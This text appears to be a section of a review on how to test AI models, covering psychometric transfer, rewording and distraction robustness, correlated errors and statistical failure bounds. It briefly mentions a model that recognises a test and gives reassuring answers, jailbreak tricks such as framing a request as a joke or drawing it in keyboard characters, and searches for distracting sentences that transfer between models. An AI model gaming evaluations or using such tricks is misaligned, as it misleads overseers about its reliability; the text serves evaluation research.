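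Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, makes a related argument that helps explain why human tests can be short. Developers of human tests try to show that the trait they want to measure causes the answers, by ruling out other explanations one at a time. If they succeed, they don't need to cover every situation in which the trait matters. Benchmark developers instead try to cover the subject with a very large number of questions. Federiakin objects that a trait such as mathematical reasoning appears in endlessly many situations, so nobody can prove that a set of questions represents them all.

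A short test for models would need causal evidence. *Position* points out that this should in some ways be easier to get for models than for people, since researchers can change a model's training data or prompt and see whether the scores change as their theory predicts. But according to the paper, researchers have not agreed whether a model counts as one test-taker or a whole population, or what a representative sample of models would be. Rapid progress also makes any such population hard to define.

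Human difficulties may still be useful even if they transfer imperfectly. The correlations for reading and for GPT-3.5 were well above zero, at least in some subjects. Xiong and colleagues note that even imperfect predictions of difficulty can make a calibration more stable when few people have answered the questions. The same method could help calibrate questions on models, where independent test-takers are scarce, by starting from human difficulties and correcting them with the models' answers.

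*Position* accepts that benchmarks rank models well. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image benchmarks from scratch, the rankings held although the scores changed. The paper adds that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, which makes comparisons between models and people especially doubtful.

The case against reading a model's score on the human scale is therefore strong, but the questions themselves can still be used. A medical exam question, for example, can be part of a test for models if someone has checked how models answer it and what their answers predict.

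### How large a difference changes a safety conclusion

Some safety conclusions don't depend on invariance. If a model breaks into a computer system during a test, it is able to do so, however hard people find the task. Invariance matters when the tester draws conclusions about tasks not on the test, especially when the result is reassuring.

Suppose no one with an ability below 1 on a chemistry exam has ever carried out a certain dangerous procedure. A model takes 20 of the exam's questions and gets an estimated ability of 0.2, with a standard error of 0.30. The developer can be 95% confident that the model's ability is below about 0.7, and concludes that the model could not guide someone through the procedure.

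That conclusion has a margin of about 0.3. If the questions are on average 0.3 units harder for models than for people of equal ability, the model's true position is about 0.5 and the upper limit reaches 1. This would happen if a quarter of the questions were 1.2 units harder for models and the rest were unchanged. Dhar and colleagues found average shifts between languages similar in size to this 1.2, with 1.14 on the word problems and 1.50 on MMLU. But if half of the questions were 1.2 units harder for models and the other half 1.2 units easier, the errors would largely cancel and the conclusion could stand, even though every question would show DIF.

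The number of questions with DIF is therefore a poor guide to whether the conclusion is sound. The developer needs to know the average shift, and a DIF analysis cannot provide it, because choosing anchor questions means assuming that their average shift is zero. The evidence has to come from outside the exam. For example, the developer could check whether models and people with the same exam score do equally well on harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the dangerous one.

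Average scores don't help when a single rare failure would be serious. In the one-parameter model, making a question 1.5 units harder multiplies the odds of failing it by about 4.5. A pass rate of 50% would drop to 18%, which a tester would soon notice. But if the test-taker used to fail only once in 1,000 attempts, the failure rate would rise to about 4.5 in 1,000, which hardly changes the score.

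This also makes it risky to skip easy questions. A person who has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of +2 will fail one with a difficulty of −2 only about once in 400 attempts, if both questions have a discrimination of 1.5. If the easy question is two units harder for models than for people, a model of the same ability will fail it about once in 21 attempts. Success on hard questions is then weak evidence that the model will pass the easy one. If failing it could do serious harm, the tester has to ask it, however obvious the answer seems to people.

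## How answers change when easy questions are repeated or altered

To judge how much one correct answer to an easy question shows about a model, a tester can use three methods, each of which supports a different conclusion. The tester can repeat the question word for word, reword it while keeping its logic, or search many alterations for the one that causes the most errors.

If the model answers 188 to 305 − 117 twenty times out of twenty, its answer is stable, but the tester still doesn't know how it would answer 402 − 156. Rewording the problem as a story about marbles, or changing the digits, shows whether the correct answer depended on such details. If the tester picks the variants without looking at how the model does on them, the failure rate also predicts how it will do on more variants of the same sort. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) measures how much results vary between reruns, and distinguishes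 this from work on whether a model's reasoning still holds when the question changes.

A search can find failures too rare to show up when a question is repeated or altered at random. Suppose one added sentence in 10,000 makes the model get a simple sum wrong. A test of ten random sentences would miss the failure 99.9% of the time, but a program that tries thousands of sentences and builds on the damaging ones may well find it. Finding it proves that a harmful sentence exists but doesn't show how often an ordinary user would write one.

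### Reworded school problems in 2024 and 2025

The best-known rewording study is GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues released in 2024. They took 100 grade-school word problems from GSM8K and wrote 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. Accuracy fell across the 25 models they tested, and they concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the same models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The variants contained larger numbers than the originals, and after adjusting for this, four of the eight changes were no longer significant. The other models may still have been affected, because a model that gets 80% of 100 original questions right has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the test could easily miss a real drop of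 three or four points.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) examined whether the last few errors on old, nearly solved benchmarks were the models' own. They removed or corrected faulty questions in samples from 15 benchmarks. On most of the benchmarks, more than half of the apparent errors came from the questions or the answer key. But the leading models of January 2025 still made real errors, and some had a clear pattern. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first more than 85% of the time. A tester who knew about this error could catch it with a question or two, as a teacher can catch a student's consistent mistake in subtraction.

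Newer models do much better on simple text problems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., November 2026) reports results for 40 groups of four related prompts on arithmetic, sorting and similar tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a 98.3% chance of answering all four prompts in a group correctly four times each. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models reached 97.5%.

### Sixteen correct answers out of sixteen

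The full exam, from Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, has 136 prompt families. Each contains a seed prompt and three variants intended to keep its logic and difficulty, for a total of 544 prompts. The model has to count objects in a picture in one family and list the colours of certain letters in a sign in another. Images appear in 79 families. Kelly and colleagues ran each of 18 models six times on every prompt, without tools.

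The usual score, pass@1, is the chance that a single rollout is correct, estimated by the share of correct rollouts. The strictest score, which the paper calls family pass^4, is the chance that a model gets 16 out of 16 right, with four rollouts on each prompt in the family. If c of the six rollouts on a prompt are correct, the chance that four rollouts picked from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

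where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. A prompt with five correct rollouts has a pass@1 of 83%, but only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four avoid the wrong one, so the formula gives 33%. Multiplying the results for the four prompts gives the family's score.

The table shows six of the 18 models. The last column is the 16-of-16 score divided by pass@1. This is the chance that the other 15 answers are also right once the tester has seen one correct answer.

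| Model | One rollout (pass@1) | Four of four on one prompt | 16 of 16 in a family | Other 15 right after one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 94% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 84% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 69% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 27% |

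Repeating a prompt reveals almost nothing about Astra, the best model. Once Astra has answered a prompt correctly, it has a 99.7% chance of answering it correctly in all of the next three runs. Its score drops noticeably only when the prompt changes. This is consistent with *PotARCin*, which found an advantage for breadth over repetition. Repetition is a useful check on Flash-Lite, however, because its answers often vary between runs of the same prompt.

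If Astra failed 2.2% of the time at random, it would get all 16 right in only 70% of families. It does better because its failures are concentrated on about 11 of the 544 prompts, which it gets wrong nearly every time. Requiring 16 successes makes the score very sensitive to rare events. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of rollouts, which alone lowered its score from 67.4% to 63.0%.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, because they solve at least one prompt in nearly every family. But a model can meet that standard with one correct answer in 16 on any one prompt in the family. Astra consistently fails those 11 or so prompts, so inconsistency does not explain its failures on them.

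### How much one answer shows about its variants

If a model misunderstood counting, it would tend to fail all four prompts in a counting family. Kelly and colleagues measured this tendency with the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if failures within a family are unrelated and 1 if the prompts always succeed or fail together. The correlation was between 0.09 and 0.20 for the 12 best models.

Suppose a model fails 5% of prompts and the correlation between failures on prompts in the same family is 0.15. Failing one prompt raises its chance of failing another in that family from 5% to about 19%, while passing one lowers that chance only to about 4.3%. A correct answer therefore adds little to the model's average score as a predictor of how it will do on a variant. Among the same 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had only one failed prompt.

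Most of the errors seem to come from the details of particular pictures. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 label the causes of wrong answers, and it attributed 73% to visual perception, mainly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. A second model's labels gave nearly the same share. Extra reasoning did little to reduce these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high lifted its 16-of-16 score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. These results are therefore a poor guide to how far a correct answer generalises in a text-only test.

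The selection of prompts may also have weakened the link between prompts in the same family. A variant was kept only if at least one of seven models failed it in four tries, which favours prompts with some difficulty of their own. Some variants also change more than surface details. The seed in the published colour family asks for the colour of the second letter of each word, while one variant asks for the second consonant, which requires an extra step.

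Different models often failed the same prompt. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 rollouts. The other three prompts in that family together produced 11 failures. Kelly and colleagues checked the family by hand and found its answer unambiguous. However, people attempted only the seed prompts, so nobody knows whether they would also find that variant hard.

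A few mistakes in the answer key could matter for the strongest models. An audit by another model flagged about 3% of all answers marked wrong, roughly 170 rollouts, as possibly right. Two prompts with a wrong key could produce that many if most models failed them every time. They would hardly affect Flash-Lite's score but would be a sizeable part of Astra's 11.

### How people did on the exam

Four people tried each seed once, with pen and paper but no calculator or web search. On the 136 seeds in the final exam, they were right 90.8% of the time. The 12 best models all had a higher pass@1, although their scores also cover the variants.

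Nobody asked people to answer 16 times, so how often they would get all 16 right is unknown. If each answer were independent, someone who is right 90.8% of the time would have about a 21% chance of doing so. The true figure is probably higher, because people who solve a problem once will often solve it again. But it can't exceed 90.8%, since getting all 16 right includes getting the seed right. Astra's 92.4% is above that limit, though by less than the margin of error. The exam therefore gives no reason to think the best model is less reliable than people on these tasks.

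Even the 90.8% somewhat overstates people's accuracy, because the researchers kept a family only if at least three of the four people solved its seed. On all 315 candidate seeds, people were right 80.3% of the time. If everyone had a 75% chance of correctly answering a certain type of question, about 74% of such questions would pass the filter, and people would appear to be right 86% of the time on those.

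People and models seemed to have different weaknesses. People were least accurate on mathematical and rule-following seeds (76%, compared with 98% for models) and most accurate on vision seeds (84%, compared with 83% for models). Across 19 subcategories, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64. The 95% interval is wide, from about −0.85 to −0.26, because there are so few subcategories.

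The selection of prompts could have produced much of this apparently strong evidence that models fail where people succeed. The writers needed questions that at least one mid-2026 model would fail. Those models were already good at sorting words and following rules, so the writers may have had to make such tasks long or fiddly, which makes people slip too. A simple scene may have been enough to make a model fail a picture question, and people find simple scenes easy. Human scores would then be lowest where models are strongest, even if everyday tasks had the same order of difficulty for people and models.

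The correlation also uses different sets of questions, since the human scores cover all 315 candidate seeds and the model scores cover only the 136 that remained after filtering. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that only the order of the categories is comparable. A fairer comparison would draw tasks from each category before looking at any answers, then give the same tasks to people and models.

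Some of the model's errors resembled human ones. In 8% of its wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of an altered puzzle or accepted a false premise. Three of the four people asked about an event that never happened made a similar mistake by naming a real treaty.

### Near-identical instructions

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the prompt but ran each version only once. They started with 541 instructions that a program can check, such as writing a blog post of at least 400 words. A model then wrote nine "cousins" of each instruction. Three rephrased it, three added a compatible requirement, and three altered the requirement or the task.

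GPT-5, the most reliable of the 46 models, followed 95.9% of the original instructions. It followed all ten versions in 78.4% of cases. The size of the drop depended on the change, as these figures for GPT-5 show:

| Versions that all had to pass | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original only | 95.9% |
| Original and three rephrasings | 90.4% |
| Original and three with an altered requirement or task | 88.7% |
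| Original and three with an added requirement | 86.5% |
| All ten | 78.4% |

Because each version ran only once, these scores can't distinguish sensitivity to wording from chance. A model unaffected by wording that randomly failed each prompt 2.4% of the time would also follow all ten versions in 78.4% of cases. Running every version several times would distinguish the two, as the six rollouts in Humanity's First Exam did.

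Some of the cousins are also harder than the original. In one of the paper's examples, "at least 400 words" becomes "around 450 words", so a writer can now go over as well as under. Most people would miss that target fairly often without counting. Still, the test shows differences between models that ordinary accuracy hides. Gemma-3-27B ranked 17th among the open models on the original instructions but seventh when it had to follow all ten versions.

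### Adding a passage that doesn't matter

A model can give the same answer every time a question is repeated and still change it when someone adds irrelevant text. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with and without a passage that looked relevant but left the correct answer unchanged. The models answered every version five times at temperature zero.

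Adding the passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, from about 59% to 46%, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. At most about 79% of the answers that were correct without the passage stayed correct with it, and the share would be lower if the passage also turned some wrong answers into right ones.

Repeating the questions and checking whether the answers agreed would have missed many of the errors. Akimitsu scored the stability of each model's answers by how many times they changed over the five runs, with 1 meaning they never changed. The average was about 0.87 with or without the passage. With the passage, models without a reasoning mode gave slightly more stable answers, but their accuracy fell by 14 points.

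These were hard problems, and even the best model missed about one in six without the passage. But the passage lowered accuracy by 17.6 points in the quarter of problems that the models had rated easiest, compared with 6.1 points in the quarter they had rated hardest. Part of this difference arises because accuracy can't fall on a problem that a model never solves. When Akimitsu left out the problems that models solved less than a fifth of the time, the trend across difficulty ratings was no longer statistically significant.

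It is unclear how much reasoning helps. In the economics experiment, models that reason by default lost 11.4 points, and the difference from the 14-point loss could easily be due to chance. On mathematics problems with distracting details, *DAGGER* (2026) found that reasoning models did substantially better than standard ones but still lost 14 to 20 points. *FormInv* (2026) tested nine models on reworded theorems. On hard theorems, the two reasoning models were the least sensitive to rewording, about two points ahead of the next best model. On easier theorems, reasoning made no systematic difference.

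Average accuracy can also stay the same when individual answers change, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) describes this happening when irrelevant text is added.

### Searching for the most harmful change

Akimitsu's passages came from someone trying to mislead. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) instead used a program to search for short, irrelevant sentences that made DeepSeek V3, a relatively cheap model, give wrong answers to mathematics problems. They then added the same sentences to problems for stronger models, including DeepSeek R1.

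The abstract of *Cats confuse reasoning LLM* reports that the sentences increased the likelihood of a wrong answer by more than 300%. One of them, which said that cats sleep most of their lives, more than doubled it. The practical effect depends on the original error rate. If a model gets 1% of problems wrong, a 300% increase brings that to 4%, and a single random test would usually not reveal the difference. The program had also selected these sentences for the errors they caused, so the figure doesn't predict the effect of an ordinary remark about cats.

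A sentence that causes errors in one model can also cause errors in another, so an attacker may not need access to the model under attack. This may also mean that the models share some weaknesses. A long run of correct answers to ordinary wordings is good evidence about ordinary use, but weak evidence about use by someone who can try thousands of wordings and keep those that produce the worst answers.

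Rajeev and colleagues write that people ignore irrelevant sentences when told to solve the problem, according to Safety News' *Outfox AI with a cat*. This seems likely for a remark about cats, but people may not ignore other distractions. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023) cites psychological research on how irrelevant information disrupts arithmetic in inattentive children.

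In *Seirênes* (2026), a small model learned to write hints that begin with a valid step and then introduce a false one, such as an invalid cancellation in algebra. The hints also misled GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. Because they are plausible false arguments rather than irrelevant text, a student who trusted them could make the same mistake, and people might be misled even more often than the models. The experiment has no human results, so it can't show that the models' weakness differs from a person's.

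Humanity's First Exam comes closer to the needed comparison. It ran a mild search of its own, keeping only prompts that some model had failed, and then tested people on the seeds. All four people solved 86 of the final seeds, and at least one of the 18 models failed at least once on 60 of those. So questions that people find easy and some model gets wrong are not hard to find, at least if the search includes pictures. However, four correct human answers don't prove that people never fail. If people got a question wrong 10% of the time, all four would still solve it about two times in three.

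## Whether model errors have a structure of their own

One reason to distrust short tests of AI models is that the models' mistakes seem to follow no pattern. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) point out that human mistakes tend to cluster at the edges of what someone knows. A person who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too, and will often admit to not knowing. They write that a language model's mistakes are spread more evenly across topics, so it might be as likely to fail at calculus as to claim that cabbages eat goats, and it sounds just as confident when it is wrong.

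If that were true, model errors would be scattered in the sense described earlier, and nobody could choose questions to catch them. But the essay offers no measurements, and Schneier and Sanders list several exceptions. Models change their answers when a question is reworded, as people do in opinion polls. Some tricks that get models to break their rules also work on people, such as saying a request is only a joke. Other tricks, such as spelling out a dangerous question in pictures made of keyboard characters, would not work on a person.

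The claim that model errors are spread evenly is at least too strong. The best model in Mondorf and colleagues' puzzle study did far better on some concepts than on others, so its errors clustered. A tester needs to know whether such clusters match those in human errors, whether different models share them, and whether they recur when the model runs again.

### Errors that resemble people's

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models short scenarios about everyday cause and effect. In one, soup is on the table when Ali turns on the stove, and the test-taker chooses whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The 433 scenarios covered 11 categories, each in two formats, one asking for the outcome and the other for the cause.

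People chose the right answer 71% of the time, and details that should not matter affected their accuracy. For example, they did better on compass directions when the question was about a distant city than when it was about a nearby painting (64% against 58%). A small open model, gemma-4-12b, was right 61% of the time and did worse on much the same kinds of question. Across the 22 combinations of category and format, its confidence in the right answer correlated with people's accuracy at 0.89.

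That figure overstates how closely models in general match people, because gemma-4-12b was the closest match among those tested. Category averages also hide disagreements on individual questions. On an extra set of scenarios that differed only in an irrelevant object, such as a jar or a teapot, the same model's correlation with people was 0.40. A tester who wants to reuse particular human questions needs models and people to agree on individual questions.

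People's mistakes were not just lapses of attention. In a second group (70 people according to the results, 49 according to the methods), participants who got a question wrong saw it again later in the session. They tended to repeat the mistake, and many wrote a justification for it. The paper reports that an initial error raised the odds of a second one by a factor of 3.8, but the basis for comparison is unclear because it describes repeating only the questions people had missed. Still, people as well as machines make confident errors without admitting ignorance.

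Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of the question. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people said that the coffee would get colder. When stew replaced the coffee, fewer than 1% said that the stew would get colder. People probably assume that the story mentions a stove because the stove is heating the stew, since it is hard to believe that nearly everyone misunderstands how stew cools. Models trained on human writing could easily learn the same convention. If so, people and models would give the same answer because they read the story the same way, not because they both misunderstand heat.

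The stronger models in the study, DeepSeek-R1 (90% correct) and GPT-5.2 (87%), were more accurate than people and less like them. Part of their lower resemblance may come from the scoring. Studdiford and Lupyan had graded confidence scores for the open models but only right-or-wrong answers for these two, and coarser scores usually weaken a correlation. But a model also inevitably resembles people less when it stops making mistakes that they make.

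The results of a much larger comparison seem to conflict with this. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) converted 258 psychology experiments from 100 papers into a common format and gave them to 50 models. They measured how much of the variation in people's average answers each model's answers accounted for. The best models reached 59% on text experiments and 43% on video, whereas the answers of one half of the human participants accounted for over 90% of the variation in the other half's, after a correction for sample size. Among open models, larger ones were consistently closer to people, and the researchers found no sign that models become less human-like once they outperform humans.

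Their evidence on that last point is thin. Only 11 of the 258 experiments had accuracy figures, and on those Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 73% while people averaged 79%. A model that starts out less accurate than people will usually come to resemble them as it improves, and the resemblance should fall only after it passes them. Gemini had not passed people on average, but the DeepSeek and GPT models in the other study had. Both results therefore fit a single curve in which resemblance rises until models are about as accurate as people and then falls, although neither study followed the same models along the whole curve.

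The experiments also used different kinds of tasks. Many of those in *COGGYM* concern judgements with no correct answer, such as how much blame someone deserves, so a model cannot outperform people on them. How closely models matched people varied greatly, even between experiments from the same paper, and Wu and colleagues could not predict it well from the topic. Someone hoping to use a human test on a model would have to check how closely the model matches people on that particular test.

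### Errors that models share with one another

Models can also have blind spots that people lack. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, used 58 Spelling Bee puzzles from the *New York Times*. Each puzzle gives seven letters, and players list words of at least four letters that use only those letters and include one required letter. The newspaper's records show how many of 10,000 solvers found each word.

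Tuck and Verma tested 39 configurations of Qwen, Claude and GPT models. Words that were hard for people tended to be hard for models too, but the correlations were only 0.28 to 0.42. The models rarely found some words that were easy for people. They found "data" 6% of the time, compared with 91% for people, and did about as badly on "papa", "illicit" and "annotation". Tuck and Verma hypothesize that models overlook words with unusual letter patterns, such as doubled or repeated letters.

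Thirty of the 39 configurations were fairly small Qwen models that found few words of any kind, which inflates the miss rates. But these models can't explain the whole result. Even if every success on "data" came from the nine Claude and GPT configurations, those nine still missed it at least 73% of the time, while the best of them found 57% and 68% of all valid words. The human figures also look better than they should, because solvers could use hints. Leaving a word off a list also differs from misunderstanding the rules, and no model used a forbidden letter in its final answers.

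The same puzzles also tended to be hard for different models, with an average correlation of 0.457 between models. This is higher than any model's correlation with people, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because the correlation between models is for whole puzzles, where random variation partly averages out, and the correlation with people is for single words.

A study from July 2026 put both kinds of agreement on one scale. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, took 120 web documents that people had highlighted for their own purposes, with 2,523 sets of highlights in all. They asked 18 models to rank the sentences in each document by importance and kept the top fifth. They then measured how far two selections overlapped beyond what the position and length of the sentences would predict, as a share of the sentences selected:

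| Comparison | Overlap beyond chance |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and a second run of GPT-5.4 | 0.272 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 0.203 |
| Median of 153 pairs of models | 0.093 |
| Two readers | 0.040 |

In a typical document of 70 sentences, each reader and each model picked 14. Two readers shared about four picks, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared almost nine. Agreement between models rose with newer generations, from 0.056 for two models from 2024 to 0.178 for two from 2026. No model agreed with readers measurably more than readers agreed with each other.

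Some of the gap comes from the procedure. All the models answered the same request, while readers had their own reasons for highlighting. The researchers also used each model's top choices but a random selection from each reader's highlights. When they treated the models like the readers, the gap between the GPT–Claude pair and two readers halved. More importantly, the study shows that models have similar preferences, which makes similar errors plausible, but it does not measure errors because there is no correct sentence to highlight.

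Other researchers have measured how often models make the same errors, without comparing them to humans. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

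Models can agree on a wrong option without sharing a machine-specific pattern of error. Exam writers design wrong options to be tempting, so people would often choose the same ones too. The answer key may also be mistaken, in which case every competent model will give the same "wrong" answer. As models improve, such questions make up a growing share of their apparent errors, which alone would make accurate models seem to share more mistakes. Vendrow and colleagues found that faulty questions caused most of the apparent errors on many older benchmarks, which suggests that this is a real problem.

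Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 open models from five families that judged the same true and false claims. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is:

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The correlation between two models' errors, ρ, averaged 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families when their verdicts were read from their internal activity. Errors in the models' written answers were about as correlated overall. Two models that each accept 20% of false claims would both accept 4% of them if their errors were independent, about 8.2% if ρ is 0.26, and about 9.8% if ρ is 0.36. A second model from a different family is therefore only a slightly better check than one from the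 same family.

The same correlation helps test writers. In this example, a claim that has fooled one model has a 41% chance of fooling a model from another family, compared with 20% for a false claim picked at random. Known failures therefore make much better test questions than random false claims, although most of them will not fool the next model.

### Errors that change from run to run

So far the comparison has been between different test-takers. A model can also disagree with itself, and Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by splitting errors into two parts. Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how much its answers move around that average. With squared distances, the two add up exactly:

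error = bias² + variance

Suppose that the correct answer is 10 and three models each answer four times:

| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Share of error due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 13, 13, 13 | 13 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 7, 13, 7, 13 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 100% |
| 10, 14, 10, 14 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 50% |

The paper calls the share in the last column "error-incoherence". For multiple-choice questions, it uses a version of the same split for probabilities. The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models, all from 2025, usually at least 30 times per question. The tasks were science and general knowledge questions, programming problems, and questions about AI risk, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected.

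In every setting, variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Difficulty could explain much of this, since harder questions need longer reasoning, but among runs on the same question, the longer ones also varied more, with similar accuracy. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions, variance's share of the error stayed level or rose slightly as model size increased.

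Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique published soon afterwards, objects that their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of error due to variance and doesn't reflect how large the errors are. If a model's bias² falls from 50 to 2 and its variance from 50 to 8, its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, although the model has become far more reliable in both respects. One of the researchers replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name for what they studied, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications.

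Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, raises another objection, that the method compares answers with benchmark labels, not with reality. A model could pass every check while its outputs gradually moved away from the truth, a failure she calls "epistemic drift". Kinne founded a company with a method for detecting such drift, so she has an interest in the problem being serious. But she is right about this limitation, and Hägele and colleagues themselves say that the method needs well-defined targets. It will show a model that drifts in one direction as biased if the labels are right, but it will miss the drift if the labels are out of date or nobody has written any for the situation.

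This is a serious gap for alignment evaluations, because a model that recognised the test and always chose the reassuring answer would have zero bias and zero variance, however it behaved outside the test.

The split between bias and variance is also less informative about scattered errors than the word "incoherence" suggests, because it compares runs of one question, while a tester wants to generalise across questions. A model may give the same wrong answer to one sum every time and get all similar sums right. Its error is then pure bias, yet a tester could not have predicted it from any other question. GPT-6.2 Astra came close to this in Humanity's First Exam, where it consistently failed a few prompts but usually passed their variants. Conversely, a model might give varying answers to every sum that borrows across a zero and be reliable on all the others. Most of its error could be variance,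 but a teacher would still find the weakness quickly by setting several sums of that kind.

### Tests built from a model's own failures

The best evidence that apparently random errors can have a findable cause comes from tests of easy arithmetic. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) turned school word problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, then gave three small models about 100,000 versions of each. To filter out chance errors, they had each model answer each question repeatedly and counted a failure only if the most common answer was wrong.

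In one template, a juggler has 168 balls, half of them are golf balls, and 2/7 of the golf balls are blue. The open model gpt-oss-20b correctly calculated 84 golf balls but then gave 12 blue ones instead of 24. The fraction 2/7 appeared in 82% of its failures on this template. On a problem about coffee, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures occurred when the recipe had a ratio with one cup of water, because the model then converted cups to teaspoons for no reason. On a third template, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures involved the number 35.

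A teacher would not have guessed these triggers, because a person who can take 3/7 of 84 can normally take 2/7 of it. But once someone has found the trigger, a few questions are enough to expose the fault. Errors were less concentrated on some other templates, and counting only repeated failures makes any pattern look sharper. The researchers also left out cases where a model failed too rarely to study, and those cases matter most for a very reliable model.

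They then used the pattern to measure failure rates with fewer runs. A program first draws problems at random and records which values turn up in the failures. In the next round it draws those values more often, and so on. At the end it corrects for having drawn them more often than normal. If 2/7 normally appears in one problem out of 20 but the program uses it in ten out of 20, each failure with 2/7 counts as a tenth of a failure. In the best case, this method needed 156 times fewer runs than ordinary random sampling to reach the same precision.

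The method combines both ways of generalising from a test. The program uses past errors to choose where to look, and random sampling makes the resulting estimate valid. It also keeps drawing some ordinary problems so that it can find failures elsewhere. But if the first rounds turn up no failures, the program has no errors to guide its search, and the method is no better than a plain random sample.

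How much a tester can shorten a test therefore depends on the kind of error. If models make the same kinds of errors as people, as the smaller ones did on everyday reasoning, a test designed for people may work once someone has checked each question. This is least likely to help with models that now outperform people. If models share errors that people don't make, such as overlooking "data", testers can collect those errors and write short tests from them. They could start with the spatial reasoning prompt that most models failed in Humanity's First Exam.

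The evidence is mixed on whether such patterns carry over to the next model. Errors correlate across model families, but the arithmetic triggers differed from model to model. Developers can also train on published failures, which may remove the listed errors but leave similar ones. To check, a tester can give the new model a large random sample of tasks and count how many of its failures the collection would have predicted. If the collection predicted 36 of 40 failures, it covers roughly 77% to 96% of the new model's failures on such tasks, with 95% confidence. If it predicted only five, the short test is out of date.

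If a model's errors are scattered, testers can only look for them by sampling at random. Repeating a question and combining the answers can reduce the part of the error that varies from run to run. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers cut variance in proportion to the number of answers but left bias unchanged. Averaging doesn't help, however, when an agent has already taken an action it can't undo, such as deleting a database.

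## What a random sample of tests can and cannot rule out

A tester who samples at random doesn't need a theory of how a model goes wrong. The trials only have to be independent and drawn from the situations the tester cares about.

### The bound after a clean test

Suppose a model fails in a share p of all situations. Its chance of passing n random trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that fails 14% of the time would pass 20 trials in a row only about 5% of the time. After 20 passes, a tester who accepts a 5% risk of error can therefore rule out failure rates above about 14%. For any number of clean trials, the 95% upper bound is:

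p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 139,000 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The bound is close to 3/n except in very small tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

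The bound is the highest rate that the result does not rule out, so the true rate may be far lower, or zero. The 95% means that the method sets the bound too low in at most 5% of tests. The probability that this model's rate is below the bound can differ from 95%, because it also depends on what the tester believed before the test. If the tester initially considered every rate equally likely, then after 20 clean trials there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 13.3%, which is close to the method's bound of 13.9%.

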